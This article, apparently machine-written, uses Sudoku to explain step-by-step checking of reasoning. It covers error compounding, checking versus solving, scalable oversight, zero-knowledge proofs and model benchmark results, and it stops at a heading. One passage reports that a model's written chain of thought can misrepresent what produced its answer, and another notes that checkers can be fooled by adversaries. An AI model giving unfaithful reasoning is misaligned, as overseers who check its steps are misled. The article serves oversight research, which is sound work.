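# Checking Multi-Step Reasoning One Step at a Time, with Sudoku as the Worked Case

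## Sudoku, multi-step reasoning and the case for checking each step

Checking a long piece of reasoning step by step means splitting it into parts, judging each part separately, and accepting the whole only if every part passes. Teachers mark algebra homework this way. The method matters for AI because AI systems now write out very long reasoning, and a reader who cannot judge it as a whole may still be able to judge each step. In Sudoku, a common illustration, anyone can check a completed grid one row, column or block at a time, even if they could not have solved the puzzle.

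### The puzzle

A standard Sudoku is a 9×9 grid divided into nine 3×3 blocks, with some digits, called givens, already printed in it. The solver fills the empty cells, without changing the givens, so that every row, column and block contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A unit is one row, column or block, so a standard grid has 27 units. A properly made puzzle has exactly one solution.

Smaller versions follow the same rules. A 4×4 grid uses the digits 1 to 4 and has four 2×2 blocks, which makes 12 units. Here is one, with 0 for an empty cell, beside its solution:

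```
puzzle       solution
0 3 0 0      4 3 1 2
2 1 0 0      2 1 3 4
0 0 0 1      3 4 2 1
1 0 4 3      1 2 4 3
```

This puzzle can be solved without guessing, because each of the nine placements fills a cell that has only one candidate left. A candidate is a digit that could go in an empty cell without repeating one already in its row, column or block. The bottom row already has 1, 4 and 3, so its empty cell must be 2. The top-left block has 3, 2 and 1, so the corner is 4. The first column now has 4, 2 and 1, which leaves 3 for its third cell. The second column then lacks only a 4, and after that the third row lacks only a 2. In the top row, the third cell cannot be 3 or 4 because of its row, or 2 because of its column, so it is 1. The last three cells can then be filled the same way.

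### Language models and their steps

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When given a hard question, current models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Grey and Segerie (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a textbook chapter on supervising AI, describe this as getting a model to "think out loud" so that people can inspect how it reached its answer.

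The terms used for Sudoku also apply to other multi-step reasoning. A state is everything established so far, such as a partly filled grid, and a step is one move from a state to the next. Someone who multiplies 23 by 47 on paper might first work out 23 × 7 = 161, then 23 × 40 = 920, then add the two to get 1,081. That is three steps, and the state after the second contains both partial products. A checker is a program, another model or a person that judges a step or an answer.

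In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze the same elements mathematically. They call a task stepwise decomposable if it splits into steps whose intermediate states can be checked and either accepted or rejected. They distinguish acceptance from correctness, since a state can pass its check and still be wrong.

### How small errors add up

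In the 4×4 puzzle, the third placement relied on the second. If the solver had misread the block and written 3 in the corner, the same reasoning about the first column would have put a 4 in the third row, where the solution has a 3. The later inference would have been valid, but it would have started from an incorrect grid.

Suppose each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes. The chance that all n steps are correct is then pⁿ. With p = 0.98, that chance is about 83% for nine steps but only about 36% for fifty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts that the AI researcher Yann LeCun raised this concern about language models in 2023, using the form (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the chance of an error at each token.

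The formula is also encouraging, because once steps are fairly reliable, each further cut in the error rate allows much longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it to calculate how long a task can get before the success rate drops to some level s. They get roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. For a success rate of one half, that gives about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

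Real models do not fit the formula exactly, and Sinha and colleagues measured how they differ from it. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning, even the best made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made afterwards, and larger models were no less affected. Models that write out a chain of thought first did not show this effect. The best of those in the study, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

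So the constant error rate is a simplification, and so is the assumption that errors are never repaired, since a reasoner can notice a mistake and go back. *Beyond Exponential Decay* also objects to uniform compounding, arguing that if errors accumulated this way, sampling several answers and taking the most common one would just collect several failures, whereas in practice this kind of voting helps. But voting can help even when errors compound uniformly. Correct runs agree with each other and wrong runs often don't, so an answer that appears in 36% of runs can still win the vote. The 36% figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly reliability falls, not as a forecast for any particular model.

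Checking each step could stop errors from accumulating. Suppose a perfect checker examines each step of the 50-step task as it appears and allows one retry if the step fails. A step then goes wrong only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.02² = 0.0004, so all 50 steps succeed about 98% of the time. Checking also saves work. A reasoner who discovers an error only at the end, and starts over each time, needs about 2.7 full runs on average, or 137 steps. One who repeats only the failed steps, as often as necessary, needs about 51. Liu and colleagues describe the same advantage in a calculation that derives a formula, substitutes the values and computes a result. If only the final computation fails, the first two steps can be kept. They then drop the assumption of a perfect checker, because a real one sometimes passes a wrong step, and later steps rely on it as if it were correct.

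### Finding an answer and checking one

Checking is useful only if it takes less work than solving, and Sudoku is the usual example of a task where it takes far less. The nine empty cells of the 4×4 puzzle allow 4⁹ = 262,144 fillings, of which one is right. A full-size puzzle with 30 givens allows more than 10⁴⁸. Solvers use deduction to avoid trying nearly all of these, but they still have to search or think. Someone checking a finished full-size grid only has to read through its 27 rows, columns and boxes and compare it with the givens.

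Computer scientists make the contrast precise by asking how the work grows as problems get bigger. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Strictly, NP is about yes-or-no questions, such as "can this grid be completed?", and a completed grid is a quickly checkable proof that the answer is yes. The definition doesn't require a similar proof when the answer is no. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, so that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

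This theory applies to generalised Sudoku, with grids of n² × n² cells for any n, and not to the ordinary 9×9 puzzle, which is small enough for a computer to solve in a fraction of a second. Checking a solution stays fast as the grid grows. A grid with N cells to a side has 3N units of N cells each, so a checker reads 3N² cells, or 243 for the standard grid and 30,000 for a 100×100 one. But Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, proved that Number Place, another name for Sudoku, is NP-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems in NP, and a fast method for solving every Sudoku would yield a fast method for every problem in the class.

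Paul Goldberg's University of Oxford course page, *NP-completeness of SUDOKU*, explains the proof. It starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete, completing Latin squares, which are grids with a row rule and a column rule but no blocks. The proof encodes a 4×4 Latin square in a 16×16 Sudoku by copying each column of the square into the first column of one of the top four blocks. The numbers 5 to 16 fill the rest of each of those blocks, and the twelve blocks below are already filled in with the numbers 1 to 16. The blanks can then take only the numbers 1 to 4. The Sudoku's row rule enforces the square's row rule, and its block rule enforces the square's column rule, so completing the Sudoku also completes the Latin square.

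Many tasks, unlike Sudoku, are no easier to check than to solve. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives Sudoku as his first example of a task that is easier to check than to solve, then gives counterexamples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, far longer than proposing one. The essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that people assume checking is easier because they think of problems in NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

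### From Sudoku to overseeing AI

People who teach AI safety care about the contrast because of a problem called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Developers commonly train models on human judgements of their output, and those judgements become unreliable once the output is too hard for people to judge.

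CeSIA's *Oversight*, part of the same textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, uses Sudoku to give a reason for optimism about supervising AI. Filling in the grid is generation, and checking its rows, columns and blocks is verification. It argues that if checking is easier than finding, people can confirm an AI system's work without being able to reproduce it, and might even hand over AI safety research and check the results. Jan Leike (2023) made the same case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk about training models on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, also using P and NP as the textbook example. Leike's practical example was a large body of code written by a model. A person would struggle to find the bugs in it, but if a second model points out a line and an input that breaks it, the person can confirm the bug fairly easily.

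P ≠ NP would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but it wouldn't show that safety research is one of them. Leike offered that as his own claim. He mentioned cryptography as an exception, and CeSIA warns about settings where someone is trying to fool the checker, because an attacker needs only one hole in a piece of software while the checker has to rule out all of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

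Splitting a task into parts is the second half of the idea. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition* recommends it because simpler parts are easier for people to judge, and says the parts should be independent and their solutions should combine into a solution of the whole. The course provider BlueDot Impact gives the example of a book summary, which a person could judge only by reading the book. If a model first summarises each page, then each chapter from the page summaries, then the book from the chapter summaries, a person can compare each summary with the short text it came from. BlueDot adds that in practice it is very hard to break every problem into simple subtasks.

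Sudoku can be divided into parts in two ways, which are easy to confuse. A checker can verify a finished grid one unit (a row, column or box) at a time, in any order. A solver fills in the grid through a sequence of placements that depend on what came before. A chain of thought is more like this sequence, though the popular illustration nearly always uses the units.

### The argument

Put together, the case for checking reasoning one step at a time has four premises and a conclusion.

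1. Correct steps add up to a correct whole.
2. A step is easier to check than the whole.
3. The checker errs rarely enough.
4. The steps shown are the ones the answer rests on.

People can therefore tell whether to rely on an answer by checking each step, even when they could not have found the answer or judged it all at once themselves.

The first premise concerns how the task is divided. A decomposition is sound if the whole is correct whenever every part passes its check. For a finished Sudoku, the parts are the 27 units and the comparison against the givens. For a chain of thought, the parts are the steps, and someone has to define what counts as a correct step.

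The second premise is that judging one step takes less effort than judging the entire piece of reasoning. The difference must be large enough that judging every step still takes less effort than judging the reasoning as a whole.

The third premise allows for checkers that make mistakes. A checker can pass a wrong step, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection. The error rate that counts as "rarely enough" depends on the length of the reasoning, for the same reason that 98% accuracy was fine for nine steps and poor for fifty. The error rate matters in training as well as in use, because developers can train a model on judgements of its individual steps, a method known as process supervision.

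The fourth premise does not apply to a finished Sudoku grid, which is right or wrong regardless of how the solver filled it in. The reasoning a language model writes before its answer may not reflect what produced that answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful when it does. *Task decomposition for scalable oversight*, a set of course notes, cites 2023 work by Turpin in which chain-of-thought explanations misrepresented the reason for a model's prediction. Someone who checks such an explanation line by line is checking steps the answer did not depend on.

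## What the row, column and block checks prove about a finished grid

A finished Sudoku is the clearest example of the first premise, that a whole is correct if all its parts are correct. The grid is correct if it passes 28 checks, one for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks, and one that compares it with the givens.

### Sound decompositions

A decomposition is sound only if every answer that passes all the checks is correct as a whole, including answers designed to fool the checker. A single wrong answer that passes every check shows that the decomposition is unsound.

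The checks should be complete as well as sound, meaning that every correct answer passes all of them. A set of checks that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Sudoku's 28 checks are both sound and complete because together they restate the rules, so a grid is a solution exactly when it passes all of them.

Leaving out one kind of check can break soundness. This grid passes all four rows and all four columns:

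```
1 2 3 4
2 3 4 1
3 4 1 2
4 1 2 3
```

But its top-left block contains two 2s and no 4, and the other three blocks fail too.

### Why the givens matter

The comparison with the givens is easy to forget, and the popular illustration often leaves it out. Here is the solved 4×4 grid from the previous section, beside a copy in which every 1 has become a 2 and every 2 a 1:

```
solution     1s and 2s exchanged
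4 3 1 2      4 3 2 1
2 1 3 4      1 2 3 4
3 4 2 1      3 4 1 2
1 2 4 3      2 1 4 3
```

All 12 units of the copy pass, since a row that had each digit once still has each digit once. But the puzzle's second row starts with a printed 2, and the copy has a 1 there. The copy contradicts four of the seven givens in total, and checking the units, however carefully, would not reveal these errors.

Any relabelling of the digits keeps a valid grid valid, so one valid 9×9 grid yields 9! = 362,880 valid grids, counting itself. Scientific American puts the total number of valid grids at 6.67 sextillion (6.67 × 10²¹). All of them pass the 27 unit checks, but only one matches the givens of a properly made puzzle. Someone could submit the same valid grid for every puzzle and pass all the unit checks each time.

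### Finding the error

When a grid fails, the pattern of failures helps locate the mistake. If the 2 in row 3, column 3 of the solved 4×4 grid is changed to a 4, row 3 becomes 3 4 4 1, column 3 becomes 1 3 4 4, and the bottom-right block contains 4, 1, 4 and 3. Those three units fail and the other nine pass. The changed cell is the only one in all three failing units. Each of them has two 4s and no 2, which shows that the cell should contain a 2.

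Two mistakes can cancel out in some checks but not others. Swapping the last two digits of row 1 in the solved grid makes the row read 4 3 2 1. The row and the top-right block still pass because each contains the same digits as before. Only columns 3 and 4 fail, and they have no cell in common. Column 3 now has a 2 in rows 1 and 3 and no 1, while column 4 has a 1 in those rows and no 2.

Swapping the digits back in row 1 repairs both columns, but so does swapping the last two digits of row 3. The two swaps produce different grids, and both grids pass the checks on all 12 units. Choosing between them requires the givens. The puzzle has a printed 1 at the end of row 3, so row 3 has to stay as it is and the error must be in row 1.

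CeSIA advised that when a task is split up, the parts should be independent. People can check Sudoku's units independently, but the units overlap, since every cell belongs to a row, a column and a block. Without this overlap, a failed check would narrow an error down only to nine cells.

### Every invalid grid fails at least two units

The swap broke two units. If every cell of a 9×9 grid holds a digit from 1 to 9, it is impossible for only one unit to fail. *Redundant Sudoku Rules* (Demoen and Garcia de la Banda, 2012) gives the proof, which counts digits one band at a time. A band is three blocks side by side and the three rows that run through them.

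If all three rows of a band and two of its blocks pass, the third block must pass too. Each row contains exactly one 7, for example, so the band contains three. The two passing blocks contain one each, which leaves exactly one for the third block. The same is true of every other digit. Likewise, if all three blocks and two of the rows pass, the last row must pass, because the band again contains three of each digit and two of them are in the passing rows. The same counting applies to the columns and blocks of a stack, which is three blocks one above another.

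Suppose only one unit in the grid failed. The other five units in its band or stack would pass, so by the counting argument it would have to pass too. This is a contradiction, so if one unit fails, at least one other must also fail.

The argument also shows that when only two units fail, they are two rows in the same band or two columns in the same stack, and all nine blocks pass. If a block fails, another unit in its band and another in its stack must also fail. No other unit belongs to both, so at least three units fail.

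### Spot checks

Checking only a random sample of the 27 units can miss an error. In the worst case only two units are faulty, so one randomly chosen unit exposes the error with probability 2/27, or about 7%. A sample of nine different units leaves out one of the faulty units with probability 18/27 and, if it does, leaves out the other with probability 17/26. The sample therefore misses the error about 44% of the time and catches it about 56% of the time.

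| Different units checked at random | Chance of catching an error that breaks two units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 9 | 56% |
| 18 | 90% |
| 21 | 96% |
| 26 | 100% |

A single wrong digit in an otherwise correct grid is easier to catch because it breaks three units (its row, column and block). Checking nine of the 27 units at random finds it about 72% of the time.

Sampling does not get more efficient as the puzzle grows. A 100×100 grid has 300 units, and an error can still break as few as two of them, so one random check finds such an error less than 1% of the time. A 56% chance of finding it still requires checking about a third of the units. These figures don't cover changes to the givens, which the checker has to compare separately with the original puzzle.

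### Which checks are redundant

In May 2008 someone asked on the newsgroup rec.puzzles how few checks are needed to show that a completed 9×9 grid is valid. Demoen and Garcia de la Banda proved that the minimum is 21 of the 27 unit checks. By the counting argument, if all three blocks and two rows of a band pass, the third row must pass too, so a checker can skip one row in each of the three bands. It can likewise skip one column in each of the three stacks. One set of 21 checks that suffices is therefore all nine blocks, six rows and six columns.

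The choice of which six units to skip matters. Demoen and Garcia de la Banda sorted all 296,010 possible choices using a computer program and short proofs by hand. Counting symmetrical versions as one, they found 39 that still catch every error and 70 that do not. Leaving out two rows of the same band never works, for example, because swapping two digits within one column of a block can break only those two rows. A well-chosen set of 21 units never misses an error, but a random set misses a worst-case error about 4% of the time.

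No set of 20 checks is enough. *Sudoku Matroids and Graph Colouring Verification*, a post on the mathematics blog Matroid Union, gives a short proof. All sufficient sets from which no check can be removed are the same size, so the proof only has to show that the 21 checks described above are such a set. If the checker also drops a block, the cell where that block's skipped row and skipped column cross is in no checked unit, so it could contain any digit. If the checker drops another row, two rows in one band go unchecked, and digits can be swapped between them unnoticed. Dropping another column has the same effect.

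The six redundant checks are still useful. With all 27, an invalid grid fails at least two checks, so a checker who overlooks one failure can still catch the other. With only 21, one of the two faulty units may be among those skipped, and a checker who overlooks the other will miss the error. Redundant rules also help a program solve puzzles by letting it rule out candidates earlier. Demoen and Garcia de la Banda found that the solving programs they tried ran about 2,000 times slower with a minimal set of unit rules.

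### Checking a solution without seeing it

A checker can even confirm that someone has solved a puzzle without seeing the solution. Suppose one player gives another a puzzle so hard that the second player begins to doubt it has a solution. The first player wants to prove that it does without spoiling the puzzle. A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure for doing this: it convinces the checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Gradwohl, Naor and colleagues (2007), in *Cryptographic and Physical Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems for Solutions of Sudoku Puzzles*, designed several for Sudoku. The simplest uses the 28 checks directly:

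1. The prover secretly chooses a random relabelling of the digits, so that every 1 might become a 6, every 2 a 9, and so on, and applies it to the solved grid.
2. The prover commits to the new digit in each of the 81 cells. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, since the checker cannot see the digit and the prover can no longer change it.
3. The checker picks one of the 28 checks at random: a row, a column, a block or the givens.
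4. The prover opens only the cells which that check needs.
5. For a unit, the checker confirms that the nine digits are all different. For the givens, the checker confirms that cells with the same printed digit still match each other and that cells with different printed digits still differ.

An honest prover always passes, because relabelling a correct grid leaves every unit valid. A prover with no solution must fail at least one of the 28 checks, because undoing the relabelling of a grid that passed them all would give a solution. The protocol therefore relies on the 28 checks together being enough to prove a grid correct. The checker runs only one check per round, so it catches a cheat with probability at least 1/28, or about 3.6%. The cheat that is hardest to detect is committing to a valid grid for some other puzzle, which fails only the givens check.

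The two players then repeat the procedure with a fresh relabelling each time. After 127 rounds, a cheating prover has less than a 1% chance of going undetected. The checker still learns nothing about the solution. Opening a unit shows nine different digits in random order, and opening the givens shows a random relabelling of digits already printed in the puzzle. The checker could have generated either without the prover's help.

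Gradwohl and colleagues also designed a playing-card version that checks all 27 rows, columns and blocks in one round. The prover puts three identical cards on every cell, face up for the givens and face down elsewhere. The checker randomly assigns one card from each cell to its row, one to its column and one to its block. The prover gathers the cards into 27 packets and shuffles each one, and the checker turns the cards over to see whether every packet contains 1 to 9.

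In this protocol, a cheat could put different digits on the same cell, hoping each lands in the packet that needs it. The random assignment makes this unlikely. The totals also have to come out right, so the cheat has to tamper with at least two cells. The chance of success is at most 1/9. A printed grid doesn't have this weakness, because the row, column and block checks all use the same digit in each cell. According to Tanaka, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Only Two Shuffles Perform Card-Based Zero-Knowledge Proof for Sudoku of Any Size*, a 2018 protocol closed the loophole by using the same card for all three checks. Their version does this with two shuffles for a grid of any size.

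Another version uses paper and scissors. The prover writes the solution on the printed puzzle, out of the checker's sight. The checker asks for rows, columns or blocks, and the prover cuts the grid into those units, cuts each unit into single cells, shuffles them and hands them over. Because shuffling hides where each digit was, a prover could pass with the solution to a different puzzle, as long as every unit of that puzzle had the same givens in different cells. To prevent this, Gradwohl and colleagues have the prover also write each given on the back of its cell, so the checker can tell which pieces came from printed cells.

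### Proofs that need only a few readings

Spot checks work poorly on a Sudoku because an error can affect very few units, and they work poorly on an ordinary mathematical proof because one bad line can ruin it. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem shows that rewriting the proof can remove this weakness. Arora, Lund and colleagues completed the theorem in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, building on work by Arora and Safra. It applies to every problem in NP, including whether a generalised Sudoku has a solution. The checker reads a fixed number of randomly selected bits, however long the proof is. A true claim has a proof that the checker always accepts, while any supposed proof of a false claim is rejected at least half the time. The rewriting uses methods similar to error-correcting codes, which spread information out so that small changes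 become visible. Copying each line many times would not be enough, as Arora points out in *How NP Got a New Definition*, because a cheat could leave the bad line uncopied. Dinur (2007), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, gave a later proof of the theorem that treats the claim as a list of constraints, much like the rules of a Sudoku. If no assignment satisfies them all, each round of rewriting roughly doubles the fraction of constraints that even the best assignment must break, until that fraction reaches a fixed level. A false proof then "must be erroneous in many places", and a few random readings are likely to hit an error. According to Arora's survey, the checker can read as few as three bits, and reading 300 reduces the chance of accepting an incorrect proof to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, showed that the rewritten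 proof's length can grow only slightly faster than the original's, even when the checker reads just two symbols and the error rate is below any chosen fixed level. The method does not apply to an argument in ordinary English, because the original proof has to be in a formal system with every rule explicit.

### Why Sudoku is a special case

Sudoku's decomposition is easy to prove sound because the rules define a correct answer completely. A grid is correct exactly when it passes all 28 checks.

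Even formal mathematics is not quite this safe. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check in full. The computer scientist Gasarch (2026) discussed it in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, after OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics, some of it with Lean versions. Gasarch worried less about bugs in Lean than about translating theorems into it. If someone writes the theorem down incorrectly, Lean may confirm a valid proof of a different theorem. The grid with its 1s and 2s exchanged has the same kind of mistake, since it is a valid solution to another puzzle. Gasarch thinks that Lean has a good track record and expects people to get better at the translation. A Sudoku needs no translation, because the printed grid and the rules already state the whole problem, and comparing the answer with the givens takes a few seconds.

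## What a check can and cannot show about an unfinished grid

A solver halfway through a puzzle has no finished grid to put through the 28 checks. A checker can still examine each digit as the solver places it, but it could be testing for any of three properties:

- A placement is rule-consistent if the digit does not repeat one already in its row, column or block.
- A placement is forced if every correct completion of the current grid has that digit in that cell.
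- A placement leaves a solvable state if at least one correct completion remains afterwards.

### A wrong digit that breaks no rule

Suppose someone starts the 4×4 puzzle by writing a 2 in row 1, column 3:

```
puzzle       with the 2
0 3 0 0      0 3 2 0
2 1 0 0      2 1 0 0
0 0 0 1      0 0 0 1
1 0 4 3      1 0 4 3
```

The 2 repeats no number in its row, column or block, because row 1 had only a 3, column 3 had only a 4, and the top-right block was empty. It is still wrong. Row 1 now needs a 1 and a 4, but the 1 cannot go in the first or last cell because columns 1 and 4 each already have a 1. Both cells would therefore need a 4, and the row can hold only one.

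Wrong digits like this are common. At the start, the nine empty cells have 13 candidates in total. Nine are correct and four are wrong, but a checker that looks only for repeats would pass all 13.

In a grid that is still solvable, a forced digit always leaves a solvable state, and any digit that leaves a solvable state is rule-consistent. Neither implication holds in reverse. The 2 is rule-consistent but leaves an unsolvable state. In an empty grid, a 1 in the corner leaves a solvable state but is not forced, since a 2 there would also leave one.

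A properly made puzzle has only one solution, so as long as the grid is solvable, the digit forced in a cell is also the only one that keeps the grid solvable. A checker can sometimes show that a placement is forced from a few visible digits, but the direct way to show that the grid is solvable is to solve it.

### Why forced placements are safe

If a puzzle has a solution and every placement is forced, the finished grid is that solution. To prove this, call the solution S. The starting grid contains only the givens, which agree with S. If the grid agrees with S before a placement, then S is one of its correct completions. Because the placement is forced, every correct completion has that digit in that cell, including S. The grid therefore still agrees with S after each placement, up to the last cell.

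The argument works for any solution, so if the puzzle had two, the finished grid would have to equal both, which is impossible. Someone who solves a puzzle entirely by forced placements has therefore also proved that it has no other solution.

The proof assumes that the grid has a solution. If a grid has no correct completion, any digit placed in it counts as forced, because no correct completion has a different digit in that cell. The grid with the wrong 2 has no correct completion, so the guarantee doesn't cover any digit placed after the 2.

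Following the rules at each step doesn't guarantee that the grid can be completed. After the wrong 2, a solver can write a 4 in the top-left corner. Both moves pass the check because neither repeats a number, but the last cell of row 1 then has no candidate and the solver is stuck. In a larger puzzle, the problem can take much longer to appear. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Sudoku as a task where "a small local mistake can force inconsistencies many steps later".

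A solver who fills every cell with rule-consistent placements has solved the puzzle. No unit contains a repeat, so every unit contains each digit once, and the givens are still in place. The repeat check is therefore weak only on unfinished grids, where any placed digit that passes the check could still be wrong. If every placement was forced, all the placed digits are right even if the solver never finishes.

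### Short reasons for a digit

Solvers have names for the simplest arguments that a digit is forced. A naked single is a cell with only one candidate left, like each of the nine cells in the earlier solution of the 4×4 puzzle. A hidden single is a digit with only one possible place in some unit, even if the cell itself has other candidates. For example, row 1 needs a 1, and columns 1 and 4 already have one, so the 1 must go in column 3. The wrong 2 went in that cell, whose candidates were 1 and 2, and the hidden single shows that 1 is correct.

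Naked singles and hidden singles are both quick to check, partly because the checker already knows which cell to look at, while the solver had to find it. On a 9×9 grid, a cell shares a row, column or block with 20 other cells. To check a naked single, the checker finds the other eight digits among those 20 cells. To check a hidden single, they confirm that the digit cannot go in any of the unit's other empty cells, of which there are at most eight.

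Harder puzzles run out of singles, and the next forced digit may need a longer argument. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 puzzles, most of them variants with extra rules and few or no givens. One puzzle, Ascension, starts with an empty grid. Its first digit follows from three observations about how the extra rules interact. An expert took about four and a half minutes to find them, and the written explanation fills a few short paragraphs. The language models tested made no progress on the puzzle, and one soon started guessing.

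### Guessing and backtracking

A solver who cannot find a forced digit can guess. They choose one candidate for a cell, carry on, and watch for a contradiction. If one appears, they backtrack, which means erasing everything back to the guess and trying another candidate. Although the guess was not forced, ruling it out can force the alternative. The cell in row 1, column 3 could only be 1 or 2, so once the 2 led to a contradiction, the 1 was forced.

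Some contradictions are easy to spot. *DIVE* (2026) gives GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, Sudoku instructions that include two tests for a dead end: an empty cell with no candidate, and a unit with a missing digit that fits in none of its empty cells. The wrong 2 creates both kinds of dead end. A 1 no longer fits anywhere in row 1, and the empty cell in row 3, column 3 has lost its only candidate, 2.

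A grid can pass both tests and still be unsolvable:

```
0 0 1 2
0 0 0 0
1 0 0 0
2 0 0 0
```

Every empty cell in this grid has at least two candidates, and every missing digit has at least one possible cell. But the top-left block is missing both a 1 and a 2. Row 1 and column 1 already contain both digits, so both would have to go in the same cell of the block, at row 2, column 2.

A checker could add a test for this pattern, and then more tests for subtler ones. But a partly filled grid is itself a puzzle, with the placed digits as extra givens, so Yato and Seta's NP-completeness result applies to it too. If a fixed list of fast tests detected every dead end in grids of every size, it would give a fast method for deciding whether any Sudoku has a solution, which would mean that P equals NP.

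Without a quick test, proving a guess wrong can take many steps. The solver may need to make further guesses inside the first. Ten nested guesses with two candidates each can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 dead ends. A checker has to confirm all of them, because the solution could be in any branch it skips. One completed copy proves a grid solvable, but nobody knows how to write a comparably short proof for every unsolvable grid.

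On a 9×9 grid, a computer can search all the branches. Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026), in *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, report that their solving program needed only a few seconds for all 200 of their puzzles. But a checker that works this way solves the puzzle to judge a step, so the second premise, that a step is easier to check than the whole, no longer holds.

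### Can language models recognise a dead end?

*FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell if an unfinished Sudoku grid is solvable. For each of 51 puzzles, a program explored the grids that a solver could reach by adding one digit at a time. It labelled a grid unsolvable only if no branch below it led to a solution. The researchers then showed models 250 solvable and 250 unsolvable grids and asked whether each could be solved. The models saw the rules and the earlier grids, could reason in writing, and were told not to solve the puzzle by programming.

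| Model | Correct verdicts | Unsolvable states caught | Solvable states wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 6.4% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 69.2% | 87.2% | 48% |
| o1 | 81.0% | 73.2% | 11% |

Guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o barely beat that because it called nearly every grid solvable. It marked only 20 of the 500 as unsolvable, 16 of them correctly, and so missed 234 of the 250 unsolvable grids. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, caught most of the unsolvable grids but also rejected about half of the solvable ones. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, did best but still accepted more than a quarter of the unsolvable grids. Models were more often right when fewer cells were empty, as one would expect if they were looking ahead, because there is less to search.

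The researchers also asked for the next move, this time telling the models whether the state was solvable. The right move was to add a suitable digit if the state was solvable and to go back exactly one step if it wasn't. o1 made a right move 70.2% of the time and GPT-4o 38.8%. The most common error was failing to return to the previous state. Some of these failures are weak evidence of poor reasoning, because a model also got no credit for going back two steps, which can be sensible in a real puzzle.

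These figures describe models from 2024, and models have become much better at solving puzzles since. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each solved none of 200 very hard 9×9 puzzles. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27 of 50 from the same collection, using about 51,000 tokens per puzzle on average. In 14 of its 23 failures, it reached the output length limit. A model that can solve a puzzle can also judge any partial grid for it by comparing the placed digits with the solution, so models have presumably become better at recognising dead ends too. But checking a grid this way takes as much computation as solving the puzzle.

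### Locally consistent moves

Sakana AI (2025), the Japanese company that released Sudoku-Bench, reported that models of the time placed digits "in a series of locally consistent steps" and sometimes followed a path that looked valid until a contradiction appeared late in the puzzle. They then either presented a nearly complete grid or declared the puzzle unsolvable. The wrong 2 produces the same kind of failure within two moves.

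Sakana AI gave no count of how often this happened. The counts from Seely and colleagues measure something slightly different. In one version of their test, the model had to commit to at least one digit per turn and could not take it back, though it could first try any number of alternatives in its reasoning. The run ended at the first wrong digit, even if that digit broke no rule. On the 9×9 puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.8 correct digits before its first mistake and finished none of the 70. Such early mistakes are compatible with late contradictions, because a wrong digit can go unnoticed for a long time when nobody compares it with the solution.

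Every model solved less than 15% of the 100 puzzles, even when it could give the whole solution in a single response. Most successes were on 4×4 grids. By March 2026, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5 had the highest score on the 9×9 puzzles, at 25.7%.

A model can fail to finish a puzzle even when a checker catches every wrong digit immediately. Orvalho and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 pictures of ordinary 9×9 puzzles and asked for one digit at a time. A solving program accepted a digit only if it fitted a complete solution, and the model could try again after a rejection. GPT-5.5 finished 21 of the 200 puzzles when told only that a move was wrong, and 44 when also shown the conflicts. The other runs ended when the model had proposed the same wrong digit ten times or 30 minutes had passed.

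The checker kept wrong digits out of the grid but could not supply the right ones. GPT-5.5 did better when it proposed a whole grid and revised it after feedback on conflicts, finishing 73 puzzles. Part of the difficulty probably came from reading the grids from pictures, and the model was instructed to output only its answer. These results therefore don't show what it could do with a text grid and a chance to write out its reasoning.

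### Training models to go back

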